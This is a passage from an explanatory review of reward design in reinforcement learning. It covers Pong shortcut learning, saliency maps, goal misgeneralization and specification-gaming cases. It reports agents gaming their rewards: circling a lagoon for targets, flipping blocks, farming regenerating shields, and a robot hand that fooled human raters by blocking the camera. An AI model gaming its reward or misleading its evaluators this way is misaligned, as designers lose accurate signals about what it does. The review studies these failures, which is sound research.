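The extra ball gives no reward in the distractor game, while in the dual-ball game the agent is rewarded for hitting it. An agent should attend more to a ball that affects its reward, whichever event triggers the reward. Testing whether rewarding hits has an effect of its own would require a game in which the agent is rewarded for scoring points with the extra ball instead.

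But in the dual-ball game, the hitting and scoring rewards would be almost the same. The extra ball passes through the opponent's paddle, so every ball the agent returns also gets past the opponent. At the speeds Beylier and colleagues give, the ball crosses the 84-pixel screen in about 21 frames, so the scoring reward would come about that long after the hitting reward for the same shot. The penalty for a miss would be identical. Unlike in ordinary Pong, the agent would not need risky shots to beat the opponent under the scoring reward, and it would have no rally to prolong under the hitting reward.

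The change in movement may also affect attention directly. In the dual-ball game, the extra ball's path never depends on the opponent, so it is easier to predict. Beylier and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they changed only the ball's speed, making it faster. Attention to the agent's own paddle rose above attention to the opponent's, and training took about 4 million steps, compared with about 3 million in other conditions. They used only three agents per condition, but the result shows that a change in how a ball moves can shift the attention profile even when the reward stays fixed.

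Rewards are also more frequent in the dual-ball game. The agent can earn at most one point per serve from the main ball, and only if the opponent misses. Touching the extra ball gives an immediate reward. If that ball bounces back from the edge behind the opponent, the agent can earn the reward again about every 42 frames until the rally ends. More frequent rewards produce more updates that credit the units responding to the extra ball. An agent might learn to attend to that ball because its rewards are frequent, because they are immediate, or because they are given for contact, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

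The experiment shows that attention moves towards an object when that object becomes a source of reward. The theory of how rewards change the weights predicts this, but it was worth confirming in trained networks because an agent can play well while attending to unexpected things, such as the scoreboard. The experiment does not show that rewarding hits and rewarding points lead to different attention when everything else is the same.

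### Is the preference for the extra ball unintended?

Beylier and colleagues present attention profiles as a way to detect "unintended strategies arising from the reward design". In the dual-ball game, though, an agent that prefers the extra ball is doing what the reward scheme encourages.

Consider what happens when the two balls arrive together, too far apart to hit both.

| Ball the agent hits | Reward from the main ball | Reward from the extra ball | Total now | What follows |
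|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 0 | −1 | −1 | The rally continues |
| Extra | −1 | +1 | 0 | A new serve |

Hitting the extra ball immediately earns one point more than saving the main ball. An agent that saves the main ball may win the point later, but discounting makes even a certain win worth less than 1, which is too little to make up the difference. If the exchange lasts 42 steps, saving the main ball and then certainly winning would total −1 + 0.66 = −0.34. Hitting the extra ball also brings the next serve sooner, giving the agent another chance to earn reward. For a single choice of this kind, hitting the extra ball is therefore the best policy, and an agent that saved the main ball instead would have learned badly.

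Whether the strategy counts as unintended depends on what the designer wanted. Suppose someone wants an agent that wins at Pong, and adds a second ball that gives reward for hits, hoping the practice will help the agent learn to return the main ball. If the agent then lets the main ball go by to earn reward from the practice ball, the reward design has failed in the way shaping theory describes, because the bonus is not potential-based and has changed the best play. Beylier and colleagues, however, built the dual-ball game so that agents would learn a different behaviour, and the agents learned it.

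The word fits the distractor game in another sense. Nobody wanted those agents to play the extra ball, and the reward gave them no reason to. The reward scheme was correct, and a perfect learner would have followed it without error, so a better reward would not obviously have helped. The cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in training that stopped too early, in the similar appearance of the balls, or in the usefulness of the extra ball as a mirror image of the main one.

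The two cases call for different remedies, but a designer can't tell which is needed from the attention profile alone, because it shows attention to the extra ball in both games. To find out whether the reward is at fault, the learning is at fault or nothing is wrong, the designer has to work out the best policy under the reward scheme and compare it with the behaviour they want. A profile is therefore more useful for suggesting further tests than for drawing conclusions. Atrey and colleagues argue this for saliency maps in general, and the researchers themselves checked a profile in Breakout by recolouring the bricks.

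### The comparison that would isolate the reward

The easiest improvement would be to add a version of the dual-ball game in which the extra ball still passes through the opponent's paddle but brings no reward. Comparing the two versions would show the effect of rewarding the agent for the extra ball, since the ball would move by the same rules in both. The comparison would not show how rewarding hits differs from rewarding points.

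The experiment needs a single ball, and the same opponent and serves for every agent. Half of the agents would be rewarded for scoring and half for hitting the ball, with −1 for a miss in both groups. Fifty agents per group, as in the existing study, should be enough to detect even a modest difference. No published experiment on Pong seems to have made this comparison and measured attention.

Hits are more common than points, so the frequency of reward would still differ. A third group could help control for this. If the agents return the ball about five times for every point they win, the program could reward each return with a probability of one in five, so that rewards for returns would come about as often as rewards for points. In the worked example of a rally, such an agent would still do best by playing safe shots forever, which would be worth 0.58, compared with −0.06 for an aggressive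 shot.

Experiments should measure all the groups on the same images, drawn equally from each group's play. Otherwise, agents that rally with flat shots would be tested mostly on flat shots, and their profiles would differ from those of other groups partly because the images differed. Reporting the size of each shift in percentage points alongside the R statistic would also help.

The main comparison is how much attention each agent gives the opponent's paddle. In ordinary Pong, the paddle's position matters whether the reward is for points or for hits, so a large difference in attention to it would probably come from how the agents play. An experiment could also include the variant in which a ball that passes the opponent bounces back off a wall. In that variant the paddle matters only for points, which would test whether the attention profile detects a difference when there is one.

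A researcher could also test whether the reward affects attention directly or by changing how the agent plays. DQN can learn from stored experience, so two sets of networks could be trained on the same recorded games, one with each reward. Any consistent difference in their attention would then come from the reward itself. If the difference appeared only when the agents collected their own experience, the reward would be affecting attention mainly by changing what the agents do, and therefore what they see.

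## Tests that alter the game or the network after training

Pong's ordinary scoring reward encourages an agent to return the ball. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents that had learned to play well under this reward by making the opponent's paddle invisible. The opponent played as before and the ball was unchanged, but the agents' scores fell to about the level of random play. The reward suited the task, but it had not determined which object the agents used to find the ball.

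### The opponent's paddle as a shortcut

Delfosse and colleagues found the problem using successive concept bottleneck agents (SCoBots), which choose actions from a list of readable quantities instead of pixels. The first stage turns the screen into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours. The second calculates relations between objects, such as vertical distance. A small neural network learns to act on these quantities, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. In Pong, the tree's moves depended mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and very little on the ball.

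This works because the opponent's paddle is nearly always level with the ball. The paddle may also be more reliable to follow, since the ball flickers. Delfosse and colleagues measured the correlation between the two heights in games played by a random agent. A strong agent wins points by sending the ball where the opponent's paddle cannot follow, so in its games the heights must sometimes differ. This happens mostly while the ball is moving away from the agent, when the agent doesn't yet need to be level with it. The agent therefore loses almost no reward by using the shortcut, and training does little to remove it.

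Saliency maps showed no sign of a problem. For both PPO and DQN agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that watches the ball and aims past the opponent.

Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test because a screen with only one paddle is unlike anything the agent saw in training. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report a better one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Their software, HackAtari, changes Atari games by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs. In Pong, it reads the ball's horizontal speed and holds the opponent's paddle at its previous height whenever the ball is heading for the agent. Both paddles stay visible and in plausible places, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is.

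| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | Score with the frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 are variants of DQN. IMPALA is an actor-critic method that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. Each figure averages the middle half of the results so that a few extreme results don't distort it.

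Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily, even though a frozen opponent should be easier to beat because it can't follow the ball while frozen. A score of −15 means a defeat of about 21 to 6, which is better than random play at about −20.7. These agents may therefore get some information from the ball, or they may only be benefiting from the weaker opponent.

All six agents learned from the same game score, yet IMPALA lost only three points. Four of the other five easily outscored it in ordinary Pong, so greater skill doesn't explain its smaller loss. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's network or its way of learning might explain the difference, but their comparison doesn't separate the two.

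### Easier games for people and agents

HackAtari offers more than 224 variations of 33 games, including Pong. Most variations make a game simpler or change only its appearance. Earlier tests of this kind usually made games harder, but an agent that fails a harder game may just lack the skill for it. Blüml and colleagues argue that a collapse in performance on an easier game is more revealing, if people also find that game easier.

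They checked this with 128 people recruited online (another passage of the paper gives 134), each of whom played one of 15 games. After practicing for 10 to 15 minutes, the players spent 15 minutes on the ordinary version and 15 on the altered one. On average, they did better on the altered version in 13 of the games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the altered version adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

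For both people and agents, the measure was the change in score relative to random play:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}$$

M is the player's score in the ordinary game, R is the score of random play, and primes mark the altered version. A value of −1 means the player has become no better than random. If random play scores −20.7 in both versions of Pong, PPO's change is −0.85 and IMPALA's is −0.10. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms generally did worse.

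Some agents fail after changes that don't seem to make the game harder. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, stopping every car reduced the DQN agent's score from 27 to 0, although IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35. In Breakout, colouring the paddle and ball red cut PPO's score from 391 to 4.

The drops alone don't establish Blüml and colleagues' conclusion that the agents consistently learn shortcuts. A Freeway agent may have learned to wait for a moving car to pass, a sensible rule in the ordinary game that keeps the chicken waiting forever when no car moves. In Kangaroo, agents' performance fell to nearly zero once the monkeys were gone, partly because the ordinary reward favours fighting monkeys. Pong is stronger evidence of a shortcut because the decision tree identified a particular feature, and withholding that feature from the agent during training fixed the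 problem.

The comparison with people is also a little unfair to the agents. The players could keep learning throughout the 15 minutes of the altered game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. People also already know that changing a ball's color doesn't stop it from being a ball. The study shows that the altered games are playable and usually easier, but it doesn't show that a person who stopped learning after the ordinary version would have done as well.

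### How far a saliency map can be trusted

The saliency maps of these Pong agents may have been accurate and still have misled people. The winning shot in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* is similarly hard to interpret. The maps showed that blurring the Pong agent's own paddle changed its output as it lined up the shot, but blurring the ball hardly did. After the shot, the saliency moved to the ball. The researchers therefore concluded that the agent was replaying a memorised series of movements.

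But this agent had a memory that carried information between frames, and the researchers blurred only the latest frame. If the agent had already worked out the ball's path from earlier frames, blurring the ball now would make little difference, even though the agent depended on having seen it. In another test, they shrank the memory's contents by 1% and found that this affected the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. This is consistent with the agent remembering the ball's path, although they note that the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Moving the ball to a new height shortly before it arrived would help settle this, because an agent replaying a memorised series of moves would not react.

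In the same work, the maps did expose a shortcut. The researchers trained networks to copy an expert player and added a few pixels at the top of each frame that revealed the expert's next action. Control networks saw random pixels there instead. The two kinds of agent looked alike in play, but the saliency maps clearly marked the hint pixels only for the agents that could use them. Of 31 students who watched both agents play Breakout, 15 first picked the cheating agent as the more robust and 11 picked the control. After seeing the maps, 8 picked the cheating agent and 18 the control. The shortcut was easier to recognize because the hint pixels had no other role in the game, whereas an agent might have a legitimate reason to attend to the opponent's paddle in Pong.

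Atrey and colleagues checked how often researchers test such explanations. They searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about an agent, with 46 such claims in total. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with further evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three plausible explanations on A2C agents, using reimplemented games in which they could set the position of every object. The best known concerns Breakout, where good players open a tunnel through the bricks so the ball bounces around behind the wall. Saliency is often high at the tunnel, which suggests the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, the saliency should move with the tunnel. They shifted the bricks sideways and mirrored the whole scene. Saliency at the tunnel grew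 when the tunnel moved right and faded when it moved left, so saliency depended on the location as well as the tunnel.

This is evidence against a general tunnel detector, but the experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually makes them.

The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it now and then, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed play by different amounts, often because the agent died early, while the saliency on the score stayed much the same. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered, but it gave almost no indication of how much a particular change would harm play. The correlations between the change in saliency and the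 change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one were too weak to distinguish from chance.

In the third test, measurements over 1,000 frames of Amidar showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency, and moving the enemies nearer or further away had practically no effect. The observer had mistakenly thought that enemies became more salient as they approached, as if the agent were watching for danger.

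### Recolouring the bricks in Breakout

The obvious reply to this criticism is to use a map to choose an intervention and then carry it out. Beylier and colleagues do this in Breakout, with the same kind of attention profile they used in Pong.

Each of four algorithms trained ten agents with the game's own score as the reward. Early on, all the agents shifted attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle. Later, the DQN and QR-DQN agents shifted back to the bricks, which finally received about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents. QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO, at around 400 points, so the game score alone would not have shown this difference in attention.

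The profiles suggest that changing the bricks should hurt DQN and QR-DQN most. Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour and measured the relative change in score, where −1 means a complete collapse and 0 means no effect. The change approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN and stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, they changed a similar number of pixels in the displayed score and the wall above the bricks. This harmed none of the agents, so unfamiliar pixels alone do not explain the collapse.

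Beylier and colleagues suspected that the difference between the algorithms came from the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which DQN and QR-DQN draw their training examples. A buffer lets a rare event, such as a profitable arrangement of bricks, contribute to many updates, whereas A2C and PPO learn from recent play and then discard it. When the researchers varied the DQN buffer between 100 and a million stored steps, attention to the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60% as the buffer grew. Agents with smaller buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents, so the buffer probably explains only part of the difference between the algorithms.

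All of these runs used the same reward, but a setting that most designers would choose for speed or memory use changed what the agent relied on.

HackAtari includes a similar test with a different result. When Blüml and colleagues turned every brick red, their DQN agent's score rose from 123 to 144, well within the noise, while i-DQN's fell from 259 to 103. The two DQN agents came from different training programs, and the recolourings may have differed in how much they changed the shades of grey that reach the network. Dependence on brick colour is therefore a property of particular trained agents rather than of DQN in general.

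### The coin at the end of the level

The Pong agents that lost sight of the opponent became incompetent. An agent can also stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. In the standard example, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents ran and jumped as skilfully as before, but went past the coin to the end of the level.

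The reward was correct in every training level, but it never distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end, because any run that did one also did the other. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough to prevent the failure.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out why a small share of such levels may or may not be enough. Suppose a mouse must find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Let α be the share of training levels that separate the true goal (the cheese) from the proxy goal (the corner), and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner falls short of the best possible return by at most 1 on those levels and by nothing on the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. Real training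 also stops somewhat short of the best possible return. If it stops within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, then it could stop at the corner-seeking policy.

This result shows that the failure is possible, but not how likely it is. The likelihood depends on which policy is easier for the network to learn, and the theorem assumes nothing about that.

The remedy that they propose is to train for the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how far a policy π falls short of the best possible return on a level θ:

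$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training averages over levels, so rare failures have little effect on the result being optimized. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those. If the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of levels, the corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 on average, but its regret on one of those levels can be close to 1. The adversary would keep choosing such levels until the mouse learned to go to the cheese.

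In the basic version of the theory, the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum is therefore guaranteed to fall short of optimal by at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the mixture it meets after training.

The same arithmetic applies to the Pong shortcut. Suppose that 1% of training games had a frozen opponent, and that a sound player could score 18 in either version. A PPO agent that follows the opponent's paddle would score 33 points less than the sound player in each frozen game, but only 0.33 points less per game on average. Training on the average score could easily leave such a small gap uncorrected, whereas an adversary that selects games for high regret would pick the frozen ones at once.

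### How well the regret method works in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid worlds. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner, and in another, it is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training levels, so an agent may learn to gather them for their own sake and keep doing so when there are far more keys than chests.

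With an ordinary fixed mixture of levels, about 10% of the levels had to be revealing for agents to learn the right goal in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

The regret methods store levels on which the agent has recently done badly and train on those more often. In the corner world, every version of the method succeeded when 1% of levels were revealing. The strongest version also makes small random edits to the stored levels and calculates the best possible return exactly. It succeeded in all three worlds at every positive share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

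That exact calculation is possible only because a computer can solve these mazes. A practical method has to estimate the best possible return, for example from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. In the key world, agents rarely did well on a revealing level by luck, so this estimate was too low and the levels seemed to offer little room for improvement. With this estimate, the version with edits did worse than ordinary training.

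The adversary can also find revealing levels only if the training mixture contains some or the edits can create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct on those rare levels, though they acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong in unusual cases. This problem does not arise with a frozen opponent in Pong, because scoring still works the same way.

### Looking for the goal inside the network

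If a network contained a distinct representation of its goal, researchers could read it before deployment, and perhaps correct it, without guessing which levels would reveal a mistake. In 2023, Mini and colleagues reported some success with this in a maze-solving agent. They found that the agent represented a feature only imperfectly correlated with the true goal, and that altering this representation changed where the agent went. The intervention is better evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the agent uses the feature.

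A later attempt on a more complicated agent had less success. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights that had learned Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The researcher trained linear probes on the network's activity to predict what the agent would do next, such as which item it would collect or craft. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that used only the game's observations. For example, a player that has no wood and is standing beside a tree will probably collect wood next, whatever its network represents. Pushing the network's activity in the directions that the first probes had found did not redirect the agent.

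Without the comparison with raw observations, the accurate probes would have seemed to show that the network stores a goal. The negative result only covers goals that a linear probe can find, and the network might store one in some other form.

Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further with altered rewards, for instance rewards given only for killing cows or only for making torches, and penalised large changes to the weights. The researcher then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to do as well on the new task as the retrained copy. Copying the changes for two tasks usually produced an agent that pursued both.

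A change of reward can act through a small part of a network. The penalty on large changes probably encouraged this, and ordinary training might spread the change more widely. The grafts also seem to have strengthened particular habits, such as attacking a nearby cow. There was no sign of a general setting that could give the agent any goal, and redirecting it to a new task still required training a copy with a reward for that task.

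### Repairing a known shortcut

The most direct fix for Pong is to hide the opponent from the agent during training. Delfosse and colleagues did this by removing the opponent from the list of objects that a SCoBot receives. The resulting agents averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots that could see the opponent, and they also played well when the opponent was invisible. They used steep shots, which are hard to return wherever the opponent is.

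The repair did not lower the agent's score, but someone had to know that the opponent was the problem, and the agent had to be built from named objects. The repair also removes information that a stronger player could use to choose a winning shot.

A more general fix is to mask the background, so that the network receives only the objects or their outlines. Blüml and colleagues found that colour changes, which had severely hurt the performance of ordinary PPO agents in some games, had almost no effect on agents with this kind of input. Most changes to the rules still caused large drops in performance. Masking is unlikely to fix the Pong shortcut, because it leaves the opponent's paddle in the input.

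SCoBots, which use a decision tree and relations between objects, were the most robust. Their performance fell by about 20% overall across the altered games, and by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games used in the human study. People had already chosen which objects and relations SCoBots could use in each game, so some of this robustness came from human knowledge of the games.

Delfosse and colleagues also found that changing the reward could remove the shortcut. When they added their reward for keeping the paddle near the ball, the agents learned to play without relying on the opponent. This is probably because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so an agent that relies on it can misjudge the ball's position by a few pixels. That error doesn't reduce the scoring reward as long as the agent's 16-pixel paddle still meets the ball, but it slightly reduces the added reward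 at every step, which gives the agent a reason to learn the ball's own position. Delfosse and colleagues mention this result only briefly and give no scores for it, but it is the closest thing in Pong to a direct demonstration that a different reward can change which object an agent relies on.

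## Case reports of rewards that paid for the wrong event

The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. An agent can also learn exactly what its reward encourages, and the designer notices only afterwards that the reward was for the wrong event. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for behaviour that meets an objective as written but misses the outcome the designer wanted. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object to the name because it implies that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

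### Four agents that followed a faulty reward

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game's score goes up when the boat hits targets along the route, not when it makes progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned from this score and found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

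As remedies, OpenAI suggests imitating human players (nearly all of whom try to finish), asking people to rate the agent's behaviour, or learning a common-sense reward from many similar games. The post reports no tests of these. OpenAI also warns that a reward carried over from other games could be wrong. If most racing games penalise leaving the road only slightly, the agent might treat it as harmless where the consequences are more serious.

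The Atari game Kangaroo has a similar fault, but in this case researchers tested a repair. A mother kangaroo starts on the bottom floor and has to climb to the top, where monkeys are holding her joey. Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys brings more points in total than climbing, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and fight, and they reached fairly high scores without completing the level. When the researchers added a reward based on the distance between mother and joey, their agents, called SCoBots, completed the level. These agents also worked from a shorter list of objects and relations, so the new reward may not be the only reason they succeeded.

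Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The agent turned the red block over instead. If the two blocks are equally tall, this raises the bottom face to the same height as correct stacking would, one block above the table. Both results therefore earn the same reward, and flipping is much easier. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. They offer this as an illustration and report no test of it.

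*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the oldest of the four cases, a simulated bicycle meant to balance and then ride to a goal. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto quote the paper's account of the first experiments, which rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

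Suppose the goal is far away, the circle has a radius of 30 metres, and the agent receives a reward of 0.01 for each metre it moves closer. On every lap the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres further away, so the agent gains about 0.6 per lap for as long as it keeps circling. A penalty of 0.01 for each metre it moves away would reduce this to zero. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that are not potential-based, and their theorem suggests adding such a penalty.

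### The same reward in a different environment

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) use CoastRunners in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, to argue that nobody can judge a reward without also looking at the environment. They think the agent would probably not have circled if the course had no lagoon or if the targets had been in slightly different places. It also matters that the targets reappear. Suppose a lap passes 40 targets in 100 seconds, while circling in the lagoon hits three every six seconds (invented figures). Circling then hits 50 targets in the time a lap takes. If targets never came back, circling would hit only three, and racing would score higher under the same rule.

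In the collection, Mikayel Samvelyan describes a case from his own work on a set of battles in the game StarCraft II for training teams of agents. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields. Damage is a reasonable measure of progress when an enemy can lose only a limited amount of health, but units of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields. The agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again. After the designers fixed this, the agents found ways to break the simulator.

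Peter Whidden's agent for Pokémon Red received a reward whenever the screen looked different enough from the screens it had stored. This quickly got it out of the starting room, as intended. Outside, it got stuck near animated water and flowers with characters walking about, because the changing combinations kept producing "new" screens. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent then explored the map. Dharna and colleagues note that the problem also depended on the agent seeing raw pixels. An agent given only the information "flowers are present" would not have got stuck this way, though it might have found another source of novelty.

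How well a reward works still depends on the environment, even when a computer search finds the reward. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used an evolutionary search to find a reward based on satisfying simulated needs. The search scored each reward by the behaviour it produced, as Singh and colleagues recommend, but only in environments without a free reset action. When the researchers added that action and trained an agent on the chosen reward, learning collapsed, and the agent did worse than one with only the task's own reward.

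In an earlier experiment by the same group, agents trained with a hand-designed reward learned to press a button that took little effort to press and reset their needs. They stopped solving the task, although solving it was the best policy under that reward. This result is more troubling for anyone who relies on mathematical analysis, because working out the best policy would not have predicted the failure.

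Methods that choose training levels can be exploited too. PAIRED, a forerunner of the regret methods tested on the cheese-seeking mouse, estimates regret as the difference between two agents' scores on the same level. Its adversary is supposed to find levels that one agent can solve and the other still has to learn. In a robot-control version, the adversary could change the resistance of the robot's joints during play. It appeared to detect which agent was playing, and made the task easier for one and harder for the other. According to Dharna and colleagues, this widened the gap between the agents' scores without providing useful training.

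### When the reward itself is learned

A reward that is difficult to write down can instead be learned from people. Dharna and colleagues describe an early attempt in which people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the clip that came closer to grasping an object. Because people saw the scene from only one viewpoint, the agent learned to appear to grasp the object by putting the hand between it and the camera. The researchers fixed this by adding visual depth cues.

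A learned reward can go wrong even if every example has the correct label. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks on an expert agent's play to predict the true reward in two Atari games from the four latest frames. They then used an occlusion saliency test, which blurs parts of the screen to find which ones affect the predicted reward. Blurring hides an object's exact position and its movement between frames. In Breakout, the prediction depended most on the ball, reasonably, since the player scores when the ball hits a brick. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it depended most on the displayed score.

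The difference comes from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest updates it in the same step as the reward, so the network could succeed by detecting that the digits had changed, without being able to read them. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help. A network learning Pong's scoring reward could use the same shortcut if the display changed in time, but one learning the hitting reward could not, because the screen shows no count of hits.

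Michaud and colleagues then removed the score from the screen. The Breakout network's predictions stayed the same, but the Seaquest network's became much noisier, as the occlusion test had suggested. Next they trained PPO agents on the true and learned rewards, and evaluated all the agents by the true reward.

| Game | Displayed score | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
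|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 259 | 90 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Removing the score made Seaquest harder even for the agent with the true reward. Relative to that agent, the one with the learned reward did better after the removal than before, even though the score was the feature its reward depended on most. The figures appear to come from one agent per setting, so this relative improvement may be due to chance. Still, the results of the occlusion test gave no reason to expect the agent to do so well.

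The test could not predict this because it treats all changes in the output as equally important. Doubling every reward changes every number but doesn't change the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the two best states may change the numbers only slightly, yet it can send the agent to a different state.

A simpler experiment shows the same gap. In a small grid world, an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners, and it covered the block when it arrived. The learned reward was close to 1 whenever no goal block was visible. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this by editing the images. When they deleted the block, the network predicted a reward although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second block, it predicted almost no reward for reaching one of them. Even so, agents trained on this reward in a world with two goals did nearly as well as agents with the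 true reward, because reaching a block still earned slightly more than not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues point out that this would no longer hold if the world contained an object that destroyed the goal blocks, since the learned reward would then lead the agent to that object.

### How people write rewards

Sometimes designers have little choice but to reward a stand-in for the real goal. To win NetHack, a dungeon game, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Untrained agents almost never do this, so a reward for winning gives them almost nothing to learn from. Researchers commonly use the game score as the reward instead. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels killing monsters.

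But people also needlessly replace good rewards with worse ones. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, to design a reward for Singh and colleagues' hungry-and-thirsty grid world, where the aim is to avoid hunger. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward value for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added something to it.

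Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward. In 16 of the 30 cases, that policy failed to match the intended performance in at least one arrangement of food and water. Distance was often the problem, since 25 of the rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners.

One participant, for example, set the reward to 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of these, and −0.05 when it was both. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns a little under 0.5 per step. By a rough calculation, an agent that goes to eat and turns back whenever it becomes thirsty earns about 0.65 per step if the food is three steps away, but only about 0.4 if it is nine steps away. So the reward works in the first layout, but in the second the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry.

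Participants' remarks suggest a reason. Most (83%) ranked the four states by how good they seemed and assigned rewards to match. But the agent adds up rewards over time, so a small reward that it can collect on every step may be worth more than a large one that takes many steps to reach. Only 30% of participants mentioned anything like this. Marklund and colleagues analyse a similar mistake, in which a good position is treated as a reward in itself.

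Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could assess had fitted their reward too closely to one algorithm. This result is less secure. They counted a participant if any reward the person had tried earlier beat the final choice by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes under any of three standard algorithms. That is only four steps per 200-step episode, and with several comparisons per person, some differences would exceed it by chance.

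Their computer experiments provide stronger evidence. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. A good reward found by trial and error may therefore suit only the settings it was tested with. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

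Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that agents should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environments the designer had in mind. If a designer has tested a reward only with food near the water, the reward is weak evidence of what they want when the food is far from it, and the agent should act cautiously. Their experiments suggest that this approach can reduce the harm from a faulty reward. Many of the rewards in the grid-world study worked only in the easier layouts, which fits this view well.

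### Checking the hitting reward

Knox and colleagues offer eight checks that a designer can make, most of them before training anything.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of behaving instead of measuring outcomes, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
| Preference order | People clearly prefer one run, but another has the higher return |
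| Risk tolerance | The reward favours a gamble at odds that people would reject, or the reverse |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents keep behaving badly, and the bad behaviour earns more |
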